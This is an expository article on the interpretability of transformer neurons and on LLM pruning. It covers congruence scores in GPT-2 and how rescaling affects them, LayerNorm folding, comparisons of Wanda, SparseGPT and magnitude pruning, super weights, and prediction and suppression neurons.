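GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a neuron's congruence with a token times its activation is the amount it adds directly to that token's logit, ignoring the final LayerNorm. Neuron 892 is far more congruent with " an" than any other neuron is.

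Miller and Neo first tried to find neurons that predict a single token by using congruence alone. They looked for tokens whose most congruent neuron was much more congruent than the next. They found neuron 1921 in layer 28 for " though", but its activation poorly indicated when the model would predict " though". The neuron is also congruent with " however" and promotes both words.

They then kept only the pairs in which the neuron was the token's most congruent neuron and the token was the neuron's most congruent token. They ranked these pairs by multiplying the neuron's lead in congruence over the next neuron by the token's lead over the next token. In each of the top five pairs, the neuron's activation strongly predicted the token. The highest-scoring pair was neuron 4142 in layer 33 with the token "i".

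So high congruence was a poor guide to the neuron's role in the one example Miller and Neo report from the looser search, but a good guide in all five from the stricter one. Those five pairs came from the very top of a ranking, so they are weak evidence about the pairs further down. High scores can also be spurious, since some odd tokens had very high congruence with many different neurons. Miller and Neo say they don't know whether congruence measures how much a neuron predicts a token, because several less congruent neurons or an attention head could produce the same prediction, and later layers could cancel the neuron's effect.

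Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, applied the score to more neurons. They scored each neuron by its highest congruence with any token, selected the top 40 in each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large, and looked for the attention heads that activate them. One head activates the "as" neuron in phrases like "as early as" but not in "such as". Ablating a head lowered the probability of the neuron's token more on prompts where the head had activated the neuron, which supports the selection, though the drops were small. The study covers only the prompts that activate each neuron most strongly, so it doesn't show what the neurons do at ordinary activation levels.

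### An objection in the comments

A commenter on Miller and Neo's post asked why they had used the dot product instead of the cosine, which ignores the vectors' lengths. The commenter said the length of a neuron's output weights seemed fairly arbitrary, "since you can always scale the input instead". One of the researchers replied that a neuron with output weights 100 times larger has 100 times more impact on the logit. That is true if the two neurons are equally active, but the commenter's point was that a neuron's activity also depends on its input weights.

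For a ReLU neuron and any positive number $c$,

$$\frac{\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}}{c}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}\cdot\mathbf{x} + c\,b) = \mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b).$$

Multiplying the input weights and the bias by $c$ multiplies the activation by $c$, and dividing the output weights by $c$ cancels the change.

Suppose a ReLU neuron has input weights of 0.6 and 0.8, no bias, and a congruence of 3 with some token. When its pre-activation is 2, it adds 6 to the token's logit. If $c$ is 10, the input weights become 6 and 8, the pre-activation becomes 20, and the congruence falls to 0.3. The neuron still adds 6 to the logit, and the network's output is unchanged on every input.

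The function a network computes therefore does not determine the size of a neuron's input weights or output weights separately. Since $c$ can differ for every neuron, one can rescale the neurons of a ReLU layer so that they rank in any order by input-weight size, without changing any prediction.

Rescaling a neuron changes all its congruences by the same factor, so comparisons within that neuron still hold. In Miller and Neo's stricter search, a neuron's most congruent token therefore stays the same, but a token's most congruent neuron can change. If the next most congruent neuron for the example neuron's token had a congruence of 2, the rescaled example neuron would drop off the list. The patching result doesn't have this weakness, because patching measures the effect on the logits.

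### Where the rescaling is exact

The identity needs an activation function that satisfies $f(cz) = c f(z)$ for positive $c$. ReLU does. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which transformations various activation functions allow, and for ReLU the answer is positive rescaling combined with reordering the neurons. GPT-2 uses the Gaussian error linear unit (GELU), a smoother function:

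$$\mathrm{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. As *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) notes, no factor other than 1 works exactly for GELU. The table shows how much the example neuron adds to the token's logit before and after rescaling by 10:

| Original pre-activation | ReLU, before and after | GELU, before | GELU, after |
|---|---|---|---|
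| 2 | 6 | 5.86 | 6.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.04 | 1.50 |
| -0.5 | 0 | -0.46 | 0.00 |

Multiplying a GELU neuron's input weights by a factor $c > 1$ makes it behave more like a ReLU neuron. The change is small when the neuron is strongly active and can be larger near zero, but the activation, divided by $c$ for comparison, never changes by more than 0.17, however large $c$ is. For the " an" neuron, which determines the prediction at activations above 10, a change of this size would hardly be noticeable.

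Shrinking the input weights does more damage. If $c$ is one tenth, a pre-activation of 2 yields a comparable activation of 1.16 instead of 1.95, and a pre-activation of -2 yields -0.84 instead of -0.05. The neuron becomes almost linear and responds to inputs that used to produce almost no activation. A GPT-2 neuron's function therefore partly fixes its scale, but it limits how small the input weights can be much more tightly than how large they can be.

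Many newer models use gated neurons, which multiply two weighted sums after passing one of them, the gate, through a nonlinear function. The other sum enters linearly, so multiplying its weights by any nonzero factor and dividing the output weights by the same factor leaves the neuron's contribution unchanged, as *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows. A factor of -1 reverses the output weights, so whether they point towards or away from a token is meaningful only together with the sign of the neuron's activation. The gate's weights cannot be rescaled this way in the common SwiGLU design, as *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out, because its nonlinear function lacks the scaling property of ReLU.

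### The LayerNorm gain

GPT-2's input weights have another freedom that is exact and has nothing to do with GELU. LayerNorm's gain $\gamma_i$ and the neuron's weight $w_i$ multiply the same coordinate one after the other, so only their product affects the computation:

$$w_i^{\text{eff}} = \gamma_i w_i.$$

Multiplying a gain by 10 and dividing every neuron's weight on that coordinate by 10 changes nothing, so the raw weights can be badly misleading. If a neuron has weights of 2 and 0.2 on two coordinates whose gains are 0.1 and 5, the first coordinate seems ten times as important as the second. But the effective weights are 0.2 and 1, so the second is five times as important as the first.

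Researchers fix this by multiplying the gains into the weights before looking at them, which they call folding. LayerNorm also adds a learned constant to each coordinate, and folding moves its effect into the neuron's bias. According to the *further comments* in the documentation of TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability, it never makes sense to treat the gain and the weights separately. The library folds them by default when it loads a model. It can't fold the division by the standard deviation, because that differs from input to input.

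The gains also need to be folded into the weights before computing cosines, because they stretch some coordinates more than others and so change the weight vector's direction. In the example, the cosine between the neuron's input weights and the first coordinate axis is 0.995 before folding and 0.196 after. Congruence has the same problem because GPT-2 applies a LayerNorm before the unembedding, so a neuron's output weights should be compared with the token's vector with that LayerNorm's gain folded in.

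Folding the gain into the input weights still leaves them partly arbitrary. LayerNorm subtracts the mean, so its outputs sum to zero before the gain is applied. Adding 100 to every effective input weight would therefore leave the pre-activation unchanged, even though the weight vector would be much longer and point in a different direction. TransformerLens removes this ambiguity by subtracting the weights' average from each of them. It also centres the unembedding, since adding the same amount to every logit doesn't affect the probabilities. For example, a neuron with a congruence of 3 with every token would change no prediction. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean. For these, according to the TransformerLens documentation of its *weight_processing module*, the gain should still be folded in but the folded weights should not be centred.

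### Does training fix the scale?

Another commenter on Miller and Neo's post pointed out that training doesn't treat all these equivalent networks alike. Weight decay, which many training runs include, penalises the sum of the squared weights. Let $a$ be the length (norm) of a neuron's input weights and $b$ the length of its output weights. Rescaling changes both but leaves $ab$ fixed, and

$$a^2 + b^2 = (a-b)^2 + 2ab \;\ge\; 2ab,$$

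$$a^2 + b^2 = 2ab \quad \text{only if } a = b.$$

The penalty is therefore smallest when the two lengths are equal. If the example neuron has an input length of 1 and an output length of 4, its penalty is 17. Rescaling both lengths to 2 would reduce the penalty to 8, while rescaling by the factor of 10 used above would raise it to 100.16. Weight decay therefore pushes training strongly away from such a network.

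Gradient descent tends to preserve balance even without weight decay. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved that for ReLU, leaky ReLU and linear neurons, training with infinitely small steps keeps $a^2 - b^2$ constant. The reason is the rescaling itself. Since it doesn't change the loss $L$, the derivative of the loss with respect to $c$ is zero, which gives (leaving out the bias)

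$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}}L = \mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}}L.$$

Each side, multiplied by -2, is the rate at which training changes the corresponding squared length, so $a^2$ and $b^2$ change at the same rate and their difference stays constant. If a neuron starts with an input length of 0.1 and an output length of 0.2, the difference between their squares is -0.03. When its output length has grown to 3, its input length must be about 2.995. *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (2022) uses the same result for networks with a single output, where a neuron that starts exactly balanced stays balanced.

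Real training takes finite steps and usually uses optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, found that weight decay, normalisation layers and gradient clipping do not restore balance once it is lost. Kim measured pairs of attention matrices. As with a ReLU neuron's two weight vectors, one matrix can be scaled up and the other down by the same factor without changing the model's output. In the language model Pythia 410M, the lengths of the query and key matrices drifted apart during training by a factor of up to about 6 in the deep layers. In a 101-million-parameter model, they ended only about 16% apart.

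Kim's *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) reports that eight public models were close to balance, with factors between 0.837 and 1.077 needed to make the paired matrices equal in length. Some compression methods rescale weights after training, which would undo any balance that training had produced.

The reply therefore suggests that a tenfold imbalance is unlikely in an ordinary model, but it doesn't show that small differences in weight size are meaningful. The argument is also weaker for transformers than for plain ReLU networks because, as the commenter noted, training probably doesn't penalise the LayerNorm gain. If so, the penalty applies to the raw input weights, and training can enlarge the effective weights by raising the gain, without increasing the penalty. Two neurons in the same layer share those gains, so comparing their weight sizes is safer than comparing those of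 neurons in different layers.

### Scores that survive rescaling

After the exchange, one of the researchers suggested multiplying congruence by the average of the squared input weights. This overcorrects. Rescaling by $c$ divides the congruence by $c$ but multiplies the squared weights by $c^2$, so the new score grows by a factor of $c$. Multiplying by the length of the input weights, without squaring, would have worked. For the example neuron, with a token vector of length 1.25:

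| Score | Before | After rescaling by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of input weights | 1 | 10 |
| Length of output weights | 4 | 0.4 |
| Congruence | 3 | 0.3 |
| Congruence × average squared input weight | 1.5 | 15 |
| Congruence × length of input weights | 3 | 3 |
| Cosine of output weights with the token | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Length of input weights × length of output weights | 4 | 4 |

Rescaling also leaves the cosine between a neuron's input and output weights unchanged. For gated neurons, however, a negative factor reverses the sign of any cosine that involves either the output weights or the linear input weights, but not both.

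A cosine measures only direction, so a neuron can match a token perfectly and have almost no effect on it. The researchers' defence of the dot product was right on this point. Congruence times input length is a score that reflects both direction and strength, whereas the product of the two lengths reflects only strength. After centring and division by the standard deviation, a residual stream with $n$ coordinates always has length $\sqrt{n}$, so a neuron's pre-activation can't exceed $\sqrt{n}$ times the length of its folded input weights, plus its bias. The score is therefore proportional to the most that a ReLU neuron without a bias could add to the token's logit, before the final LayerNorm. The weights don't show how close the neuron comes to that limit on real text, because that depends on its inputs.

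Ablation avoids the problem of scale because it measures the network's output. *Same Function, Different Gradients* tests this on attention heads in text classifiers, which researchers often rank by the size of the gradients of their weights. Gradients shrink when weights grow, so they depend on scale just as weight sizes do. Kim rescaled the heads in 66 tests without changing any predicted label. In the median test, rescaling moved two of the three heads with the largest gradients out of the top three. The top three by ablation stayed the same in every test, as did the top three by a score that multiplies the length of the weights by the length of their gradient.

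## Pruning tests of weight size and of weight times input

Kim's test covered a handful of attention heads in each model. Pruning can test a score on millions of weights at once. To make a model smaller or faster, engineers score every weight, set the lowest-scoring ones to zero and measure how much worse the model becomes. If the damage is small, the score has identified weights the model doesn't need. The share of weights set to zero is called the sparsity. The same test works on virtual weights between distant components.

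Magnitude pruning, the simplest method, scores each weight by its absolute value. *Wanda++* (2025) notes that this assumes the inputs are of similar size. The scores also depend on how a neuron is scaled. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias by ten and dividing its output weights by ten doesn't change what the network computes, but magnitude pruning would then tend to keep the input weights and delete the output weights.

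### Scores based on the curvature of the error

Around 1990, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, argued against treating magnitude as importance. They defined a weight's saliency as the rise in training error when that weight is deleted. Measuring this for every weight would have taken too long, so they estimated it. At the end of training the error has no slope, and the effect of a small change in a weight depends on how sharply the error curves. If $h_{kk}$ is the second derivative of the error with respect to weight $w_k$, deleting the weight raises the error by about

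$$s_k = \tfrac{1}{2}h_{kk}w_k^2.$$

A weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 1 has a saliency of 0.125. A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 100 has a saliency of 0.5, so it is more important despite being a fifth of the size.

Le Cun and colleagues tried this on a network with 2,578 parameters that recognized handwritten digits. Deleting parameters in order of saliency raised the error much less than deleting them in order of size. Size was still a much better guide than chance, since random deletion raised the error so much that its curve didn't fit on the same graph. The saliencies correctly predicted the total rise in error for about the first 800 deletions. After that they underestimated it, partly because the formula treats each deletion as independent of the others.

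Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, dropped the assumption of independence. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the whole matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian $H$, which also records how weights interact. It adjusts the remaining weights after each deletion to make up for the loss, and its score is the rise in error that remains after the adjustment:

$$L_q = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}.$$

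Take a linear neuron with three inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Inputs 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.9, and input 3 is independent of both. If the error is half the mean squared change in the neuron's output, the scores are:

| Input | Weight | Optimal Brain Damage | Optimal Brain Surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.095 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Magnitude pruning and Optimal Brain Damage would both delete the weight on input 3. Optimal Brain Surgeon would delete the weight on input 1 or input 2, because adjusting the other weight can make up for most of the loss. If it deletes the weight on input 1, it raises the weight on input 2 from 1 to 1.9.

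Hassibi and Stork compared the three methods on a nine-weight network trained on XOR, where the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Each method deleted a different weight. Only the network pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon could still solve the task, and the other two failed even after retraining. When Hassibi and Stork trained the network from other starting points, the simpler methods sometimes chose the right weight, but only Optimal Brain Surgeon did so every time.

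### Outlier dimensions and the Wanda score

Magnitude pruning nevertheless remained a standard method and worked well on many smaller networks, but it failed on large language models. In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) pruned OPT-175B without retraining it. Magnitude pruning preserved accuracy only up to 10% sparsity, and accuracy collapsed beyond 30%. Their own method, which approximates Optimal Brain Surgeon one layer at a time, reached 60% sparsity with little loss of accuracy.

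Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, attributed the failure to outlier dimensions. Earlier work had found that in models above about 6 billion parameters, a few coordinates of the hidden state carry values around 100 times larger than the rest. A small weight on one of these coordinates can affect the neuron more than a large weight elsewhere. Their method, Wanda, therefore multiplies the weight by the size of its input:

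$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2.$$

$W_{ij}$ is the weight from input $j$ to output $i$, and $\lVert X_j\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the input's squared values over all the tokens in a sample of text. The weight is the same for every token, so the score measures how large the weight-input product typically is on that text. If a neuron has weights of 0.5 and 0.1, and their inputs have norms of 1 and 20, the scores are 0.5 and 2.0. Magnitude pruning would delete the weight of 0.1, while Wanda would delete the weight of 0.5.

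Wanda compares weights only within a row of the matrix, which holds the weights that enter one neuron, and deletes the same share of every row. Rescaling a ReLU neuron therefore doesn't change which weights Wanda deletes. Multiplying the neuron's input weights by 10 multiplies every score in its row by 10, so their order stays the same. Dividing its output weights by 10 leaves their scores unchanged, because their inputs are now 10 times larger. A change in the LayerNorm gain cancels in the same way.

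The score is also closely related to the second-order methods. If the error is half the summed squared change in one linear neuron's output, the second derivative for weight $j$ is $\lVert X_j\rVert_2^2$, and Optimal Brain Damage's saliency is half the square of the Wanda score. Sun and colleagues therefore describe Wanda as a revival of Optimal Brain Damage, applied to each neuron's output instead of the whole network's error.

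They compared the methods by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that found $n$ tokens equally likely at every step would have a perplexity of $n$, so lower is better. The table shows the results on WikiText after deleting half of the weights in the linear layers, without retraining:

| Model | Unpruned | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 5.68 | 17.29 | 7.26 | 7.22 |
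| LLaMA-13B | 5.09 | 20.21 | 6.15 | 6.21 |
| LLaMA-30B | 4.77 | 7.54 | 5.24 | 5.31 |
| LLaMA-65B | 3.56 | 5.90 | 4.57 | 4.57 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 3.12 | 4.98 | 3.98 | 3.98 |

Wanda beat magnitude pruning on every model and matched SparseGPT, which also uses correlations between inputs and adjusts the remaining weights. At 50% sparsity, those additions gave almost no improvement. At 70%, adjusting the remaining weights lowered Wanda's perplexity on LLaMA-7B from 84.50 to 29.65.

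The magnitude column compares weights across a whole layer, so part of its disadvantage could come from the grouping and not from the score. Sun and colleagues tested other groupings on LLaMA-7B. With weights compared within each neuron, magnitude pruning had a perplexity of 13.41, still far above Wanda's 7.26. When they compared only weights that act on the same input, it fell to 8.86. Wanda and SparseGPT's score gave the same 8.86 in that grouping, because the size of a shared input doesn't affect how the weights rank. Most of the damage from magnitude pruning therefore came from comparing weights that act on different inputs.

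Magnitude pruning can delete mostly the same weights as Wanda and still perform worse. In layer 14 of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, *All-in-One* (2026) found that magnitude pruning also deleted more than 90% of the weights that Wanda deleted. The rank correlation between the Wanda score and weight size was 0.94 in Qwen3-4B and 0.96 in Llama-3.1-8B. These correlations alone don't show whether the input norms are worth computing. If the overlap is similar in the models that Sun and colleagues pruned, the large differences in perplexity come from a small minority of the deletions.

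### Super weights

A single weight can matter more than thousands of larger ones. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, deleted one weight from Llama-7B and compared the result with deleting the 7,000 other largest weights, some of them larger than the one they had singled out:

| Llama-7B | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Average accuracy on seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
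| Original | 5.67 | 70.11% |
| Without the super weight | 1,211 | 35.14% |
| Without the 7,000 other largest weights | 6.08 | 69.22% |

The super weight is one of the output weights of neuron 7003 in layer 2. Ranking weights by size would not have set it apart from several thousand other candidates. Yu and colleagues found it by running a single prompt and looking for spikes in the values entering and leaving each layer's output-weight matrix. In layer 2, one input and one output were enormous. The output was approximately equal to a single weight-input product, and the positions of the two spikes identified the weight.

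Magnitude pruning would keep this weight at any ordinary sparsity, because it is still among the largest few thousand out of billions. Super weights therefore show that size is a poor guide to which large weights matter, but they don't explain why magnitude pruning damages language models.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test on ten models. In five, they deleted the one to six super weights per model that Yu and colleagues had published, and perplexity rose to the thousands or higher in all five. In the other five, they deleted the two largest weights in the MLP output matrices, which had almost no effect. The largest weights in one of these models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, were about 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, where the published super weights are critical.

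The experiment confirms that weight size alone fails to find super weights, but it doesn't establish their conclusion that super weights are not universal. They never searched the second group of models for activation spikes, and those models may have super weights that are not their largest weights. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports a similar concentration in models that send each token to a few of many subnetworks, or experts, and rely heavily on a handful of them.

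### The scores in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies still use magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT as baselines, mostly for newer methods that beat all three. How much the choice of score matters depends heavily on the sparsity. *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction* (2026) gives these perplexities for LLaMA-2-13B:

| Sparsity | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
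|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.59 | 4.60 | 4.59 |
| 30% | 4.82 | 4.79 | 4.78 |
| 50% | 6.37 | 5.59 | 5.63 |
| 60% | 11.22 | 7.02 | 7.74 |
| 70% | 275.23 | 45.77 | 18.04 |

At up to 30% sparsity, any of the three scores is adequate for this model. At 70%, SparseGPT's adjustments greatly reduce perplexity, but even with them it is about four times that of the unpruned model.

Newer results also complicate the explanation based on outlier dimensions. In *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) pruned OPT-1.3B, a model well below the size at which the extreme outliers were said to emerge. At 50% sparsity, magnitude pruning raised its perplexity from 14.61 to 1,818, while Wanda raised it only to 18.39. Input sizes evidently differ enough to ruin magnitude pruning in much smaller models too.

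At 90% sparsity, none of the older methods leaves a usable model. The perplexity of LLaMA-2-7B, 5.47 before pruning, rises to about 48,000 with magnitude pruning, 6,477 with Wanda and 1,369 with SparseGPT. Randrianantenaina and colleagues reach 20.98 by deleting weights in 32 stages and training a small part of the model between stages. Their score multiplies a weight's absolute value by the average absolute gradient of the model's loss with respect to that weight. Unlike Wanda's score, it accounts for how later layers use the neuron's output. Rescaling does not change it, which is also true of the weight-times-gradient score in Kim's test.

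Replacing this score with weight size alone, with everything else unchanged, raised perplexity from 6.66 to 6.71 at 50% sparsity and from 20.98 to 32.64 at 90%. Keeping the gradient score but removing the training between stages raised perplexity to 463 at 90%. Retraining can therefore make up for most of the errors of a bad score, so a pruned model's good performance after retraining is weak evidence for the score used to prune it.

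Gradients also help without much retraining. *Wanda++* adds gradients computed within each block of the model to the Wanda score and makes small corrections to the weights. According to *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026), this lowers perplexity by up to 32% compared with Wanda. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) points out that the sample text and the share of weights deleted from each layer also affect the outcome, so two scores can be compared fairly only if they are tested with the same text and the same shares.

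### Deletable weights and the roles of neurons

A weight that is safe to delete may still be useful, because another weight can do the same job. In the three-input example, deleting the weight on input 1 raises the loss by only 0.095 once the weight on input 2 has adjusted. Deleting the weight on input 2 as well would then raise the loss by a further 1.805. Low scores for the two weights separately are therefore no evidence that the neuron ignores what the two inputs have in common.

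Wanda's score gives even less information about whole neurons. Wanda deletes the same share of weights from every row, so it never compares one neuron with another, and a neuron whose output no later layer uses keeps as many input weights as any other. Unlike Knittel and Pfister's score, Wanda's can also be high for a constant input. It can be high for a suppressor variable too.

The amount of damage also depends on what one measures. When Le Cun and colleagues removed the entire second-to-last layer of an earlier digit-reading network, its squared error on the training examples rose tenfold, but it misclassified fewer test digits. Perplexity has a similar limitation, because it averages over a body of text and may barely change when the model loses something it rarely needs. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into more interpretable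 parts, to study how pruning by magnitude and by Wanda changes a model's features.

Pruning can help with interpretation by leaving fewer weights to interpret. On one benchmark based on logical rules, Optimal Brain Surgeon reduced a network from 58 weights to 14 with no loss of accuracy, and Hassibi and Stork note that the rules can be recovered from the remaining weights. Someone still has to work out what those 14 weights compute together, and a language model with half its weights pruned still has billions.

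The damage from deleting even a super weight did not reveal its role. Yu and colleagues needed further experiments to learn that the weight creates a huge activation, which later layers carry forward, and that it makes common words such as "the" less likely. Restoring only that activation after deleting the weight recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect accuracy in some other way.

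## Roles read from output weights in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues tried to assign roles to GPT-2's neurons from the weights alone. Miller and Neo had compared a neuron's output weights with individual tokens, and Gurnee and colleagues extended the comparison to the whole vocabulary at once.

### One number for every token

Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the unembedding,

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathbf{W}_U\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}},$$

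gives one number for each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. The number $z_t$ is the neuron's congruence with token $t$, its direct effect on that token's logit per unit of activation. Nobody can read such a list for every neuron, so Gurnee and colleagues looked at the shape of its distribution. If the numbers have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\text{skew} = \operatorname{mean}_t\left(\frac{z_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^3, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \operatorname{mean}_t\left(\frac{z_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4.$$

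Cubing preserves signs, so the skew is positive when the extreme values lie mostly above the mean and negative when they lie mostly below it. The fourth power removes the signs and magnifies extreme values, so the kurtosis is high when the neuron affects a few tokens far more than the rest. A normal distribution has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. Some researchers subtract 3 and call the result excess kurtosis.

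Here are four neurons in an imaginary model with 100 tokens:

| Effect on the logits | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 for one token, 0 for the rest | 0.25 | 9.8 | 98 |
| -5 for one token, 0 for the rest | 0.25 | -9.8 | 98 |
| +1 for 50 tokens, -1 for the other 50 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| +5 for one token, -5 for another, 0 for the rest | 0.5 | 0 | 50 |

Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron like the one in the first row a prediction neuron because it makes a small set of tokens more likely. The second row shows a suppression neuron. The third shows a partition neuron, which divides the vocabulary into two groups, making one more likely and the other less likely. Its variance distinguishes it from the other types. The neuron in the last row has high kurtosis but no skew, so it fits none of these types well.

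In GPT-2 medium, one prediction neuron raises the logits of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. One suppression neuron lowers the logits of tokens that contain an open parenthesis, and one partition neuron favours tokens that begin with a space over tokens that don't.

Skew and kurtosis don't depend on the scale of the weights, so they avoid the rescaling problem that affects congruence. Variance does depend on scale, but Gurnee and colleagues calculated all three statistics from cosines, which don't. A neuron with almost no influence on the logits can therefore have the same kurtosis as the year neuron.

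A high kurtosis also doesn't mean that the affected tokens belong together. If a neuron raises a fraction $p$ of the vocabulary by equal amounts and leaves the rest alone, its kurtosis is

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 3,$$

which depends only on the size of the set. Three hundred random tokens would give the same result as three hundred years. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also compared the effects with several hundred automatically generated labels, such as whether a token contains a digit. The formula also shows that a neuron promoting more than about 8% of the vocabulary equally would fall below a kurtosis of 10, the cut-off they used when plotting the skews of strongly peaked neurons.

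### Where prediction and suppression neurons appear

The researchers calculated these statistics for every neuron in five copies of GPT-2 medium, trained from different random starting weights. In all five, prediction neurons became increasingly common after about the halfway point of the network. At the very end, the number of suppression neurons suddenly became much larger.

The copies agree, so the pattern is not an accident of their starting weights. It could still have been specific to GPT-2, which uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so Gurnee and colleagues repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The results were largely the same.

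Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, applied the test to 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families. Prediction neurons were most common about 85% of the way through the layers, after which suppression neurons outnumbered them. In the Phi models, up to nearly 15% of a layer's neurons were prediction neurons and 25% were suppression neurons, five to eight times the density in GPT-2.

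Lad and colleagues also applied the unembedding after every layer to get an intermediate prediction, which moved towards the model's final prediction as prediction neurons became common. That fits their name, but it is a correlation across layers. Lad and colleagues deleted whole layers to see how the output changed, but did not delete the prediction neurons separately.

The pattern has held in newer designs. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) examines models that run the same block of layers several times. In most of them, the prediction and suppression neurons are in the closing layers, which run only once, although one model, Ouro, also has some in the repeated block. The pattern is also a product of training. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 through training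 and found that the median excess kurtosis started near zero and rose sharply early on, most in the middle and final layers.

The test covers only direct effects on the logits, so the scarcity of such neurons in the first half of a model is weak evidence about what the early neurons do. An early neuron could promote years by activating year neurons in later layers, and its own output weights would look unremarkable. The labels are most reliable in the last layer, where only the final LayerNorm and the unembedding come after the neuron.

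The number of neurons that receive a label depends on the cut-offs. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) applied the scheme to OLMo-7B and had to choose its own cut-offs. It fixed the number of partition neurons at 1,000, then set the kurtosis threshold high enough that no neuron fell into two classes, which required an excess kurtosis of 231. This gave 1,319 prediction neurons and 410 suppression neurons, again mostly in the final layers. Of the model's 352,256 neurons, 349,521 received no label.

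OLMo's neurons are gated, so telling the two types apart requires both the skew and the sign of the activation. Gerstner and Schütze guessed each neuron's usual sign from the cosine between its two input vectors, a method they describe as not very trustworthy. The split between 1,319 and 410 is therefore uncertain.

### Suppression neurons fire before the tokens they suppress

Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress, such as "1970" for a neuron that suppresses years. This is the reverse of what one might expect, which is that such a neuron would fire when a year would be out of place.

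They suspect that these neurons fire when a year is "plausible but not certain", and that they correct overconfidence. Suppose a model gives years a combined probability of 90% in contexts where a year follows only 70% of the time. Its average loss for predicting whether a year comes next is 0.76. A suppression neuron that lowers the 90% to 70% reduces the loss to 0.61, even though it lowers the probability the model gives the right answer in most of these contexts.

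Gurnee and colleagues also found many prediction and suppression neurons for the same kinds of token. They take this as evidence that the model combines many imperfect estimates into a more reliable one. Lad and colleagues tested part of this idea by training simple classifiers to tell from neuron activations whether the next token was "ing". The best single-neuron classifiers used suppression neurons and did about as well as the model. Classifiers that combined several neurons did better than single-neuron ones, and combinations of prediction neurons beat the model's average accuracy. The activations therefore contain the information needed to make a more reliable estimate, but the classifiers' success doesn't show that the model combines the activations in the same way.

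A year-suppressing neuron fires just before years, so someone who looked only at the texts that activate it would probably call it a year predictor. Its output weights show that it suppresses years but not when it fires, so a label based on their kurtosis and skew describes only the neuron's output.

### Large weights and the start of the text

Gurnee and colleagues also used weight norm as a simpler sign of a neuron's importance. The models were trained with weight decay, which penalizes large weights, so they reasoned that a neuron with a large norm must be useful enough to justify the penalty. When they examined the neurons with the largest norms in one copy of GPT-2 medium, most responded to the token that marks the beginning of the text, and the researchers considered them relatively uninteresting. One exception, with the fifteenth-largest norm, was an entropy neuron, which affects the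 model's confidence but has almost no direct effect on the logits.

The result counts against using the norm to find neurons that detect interesting features. It is weaker evidence that large-norm neurons are unimportant, because activity at the first token can affect the whole text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) traces the unusually large residual stream at the first token to a few neurons, and setting those neurons to zero shrank it. In a related test on LLaMA-3 8B, *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) removed the first MLP block's output at the first token only. The sink rate, which measures how strongly attention heads concentrate on that token, fell to zero from between 0.85 and 1. Neither study chose neurons by their weight norm, so the experiments don't support using the norm this way, but they show that a neuron can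 matter even if it fires only once per text.

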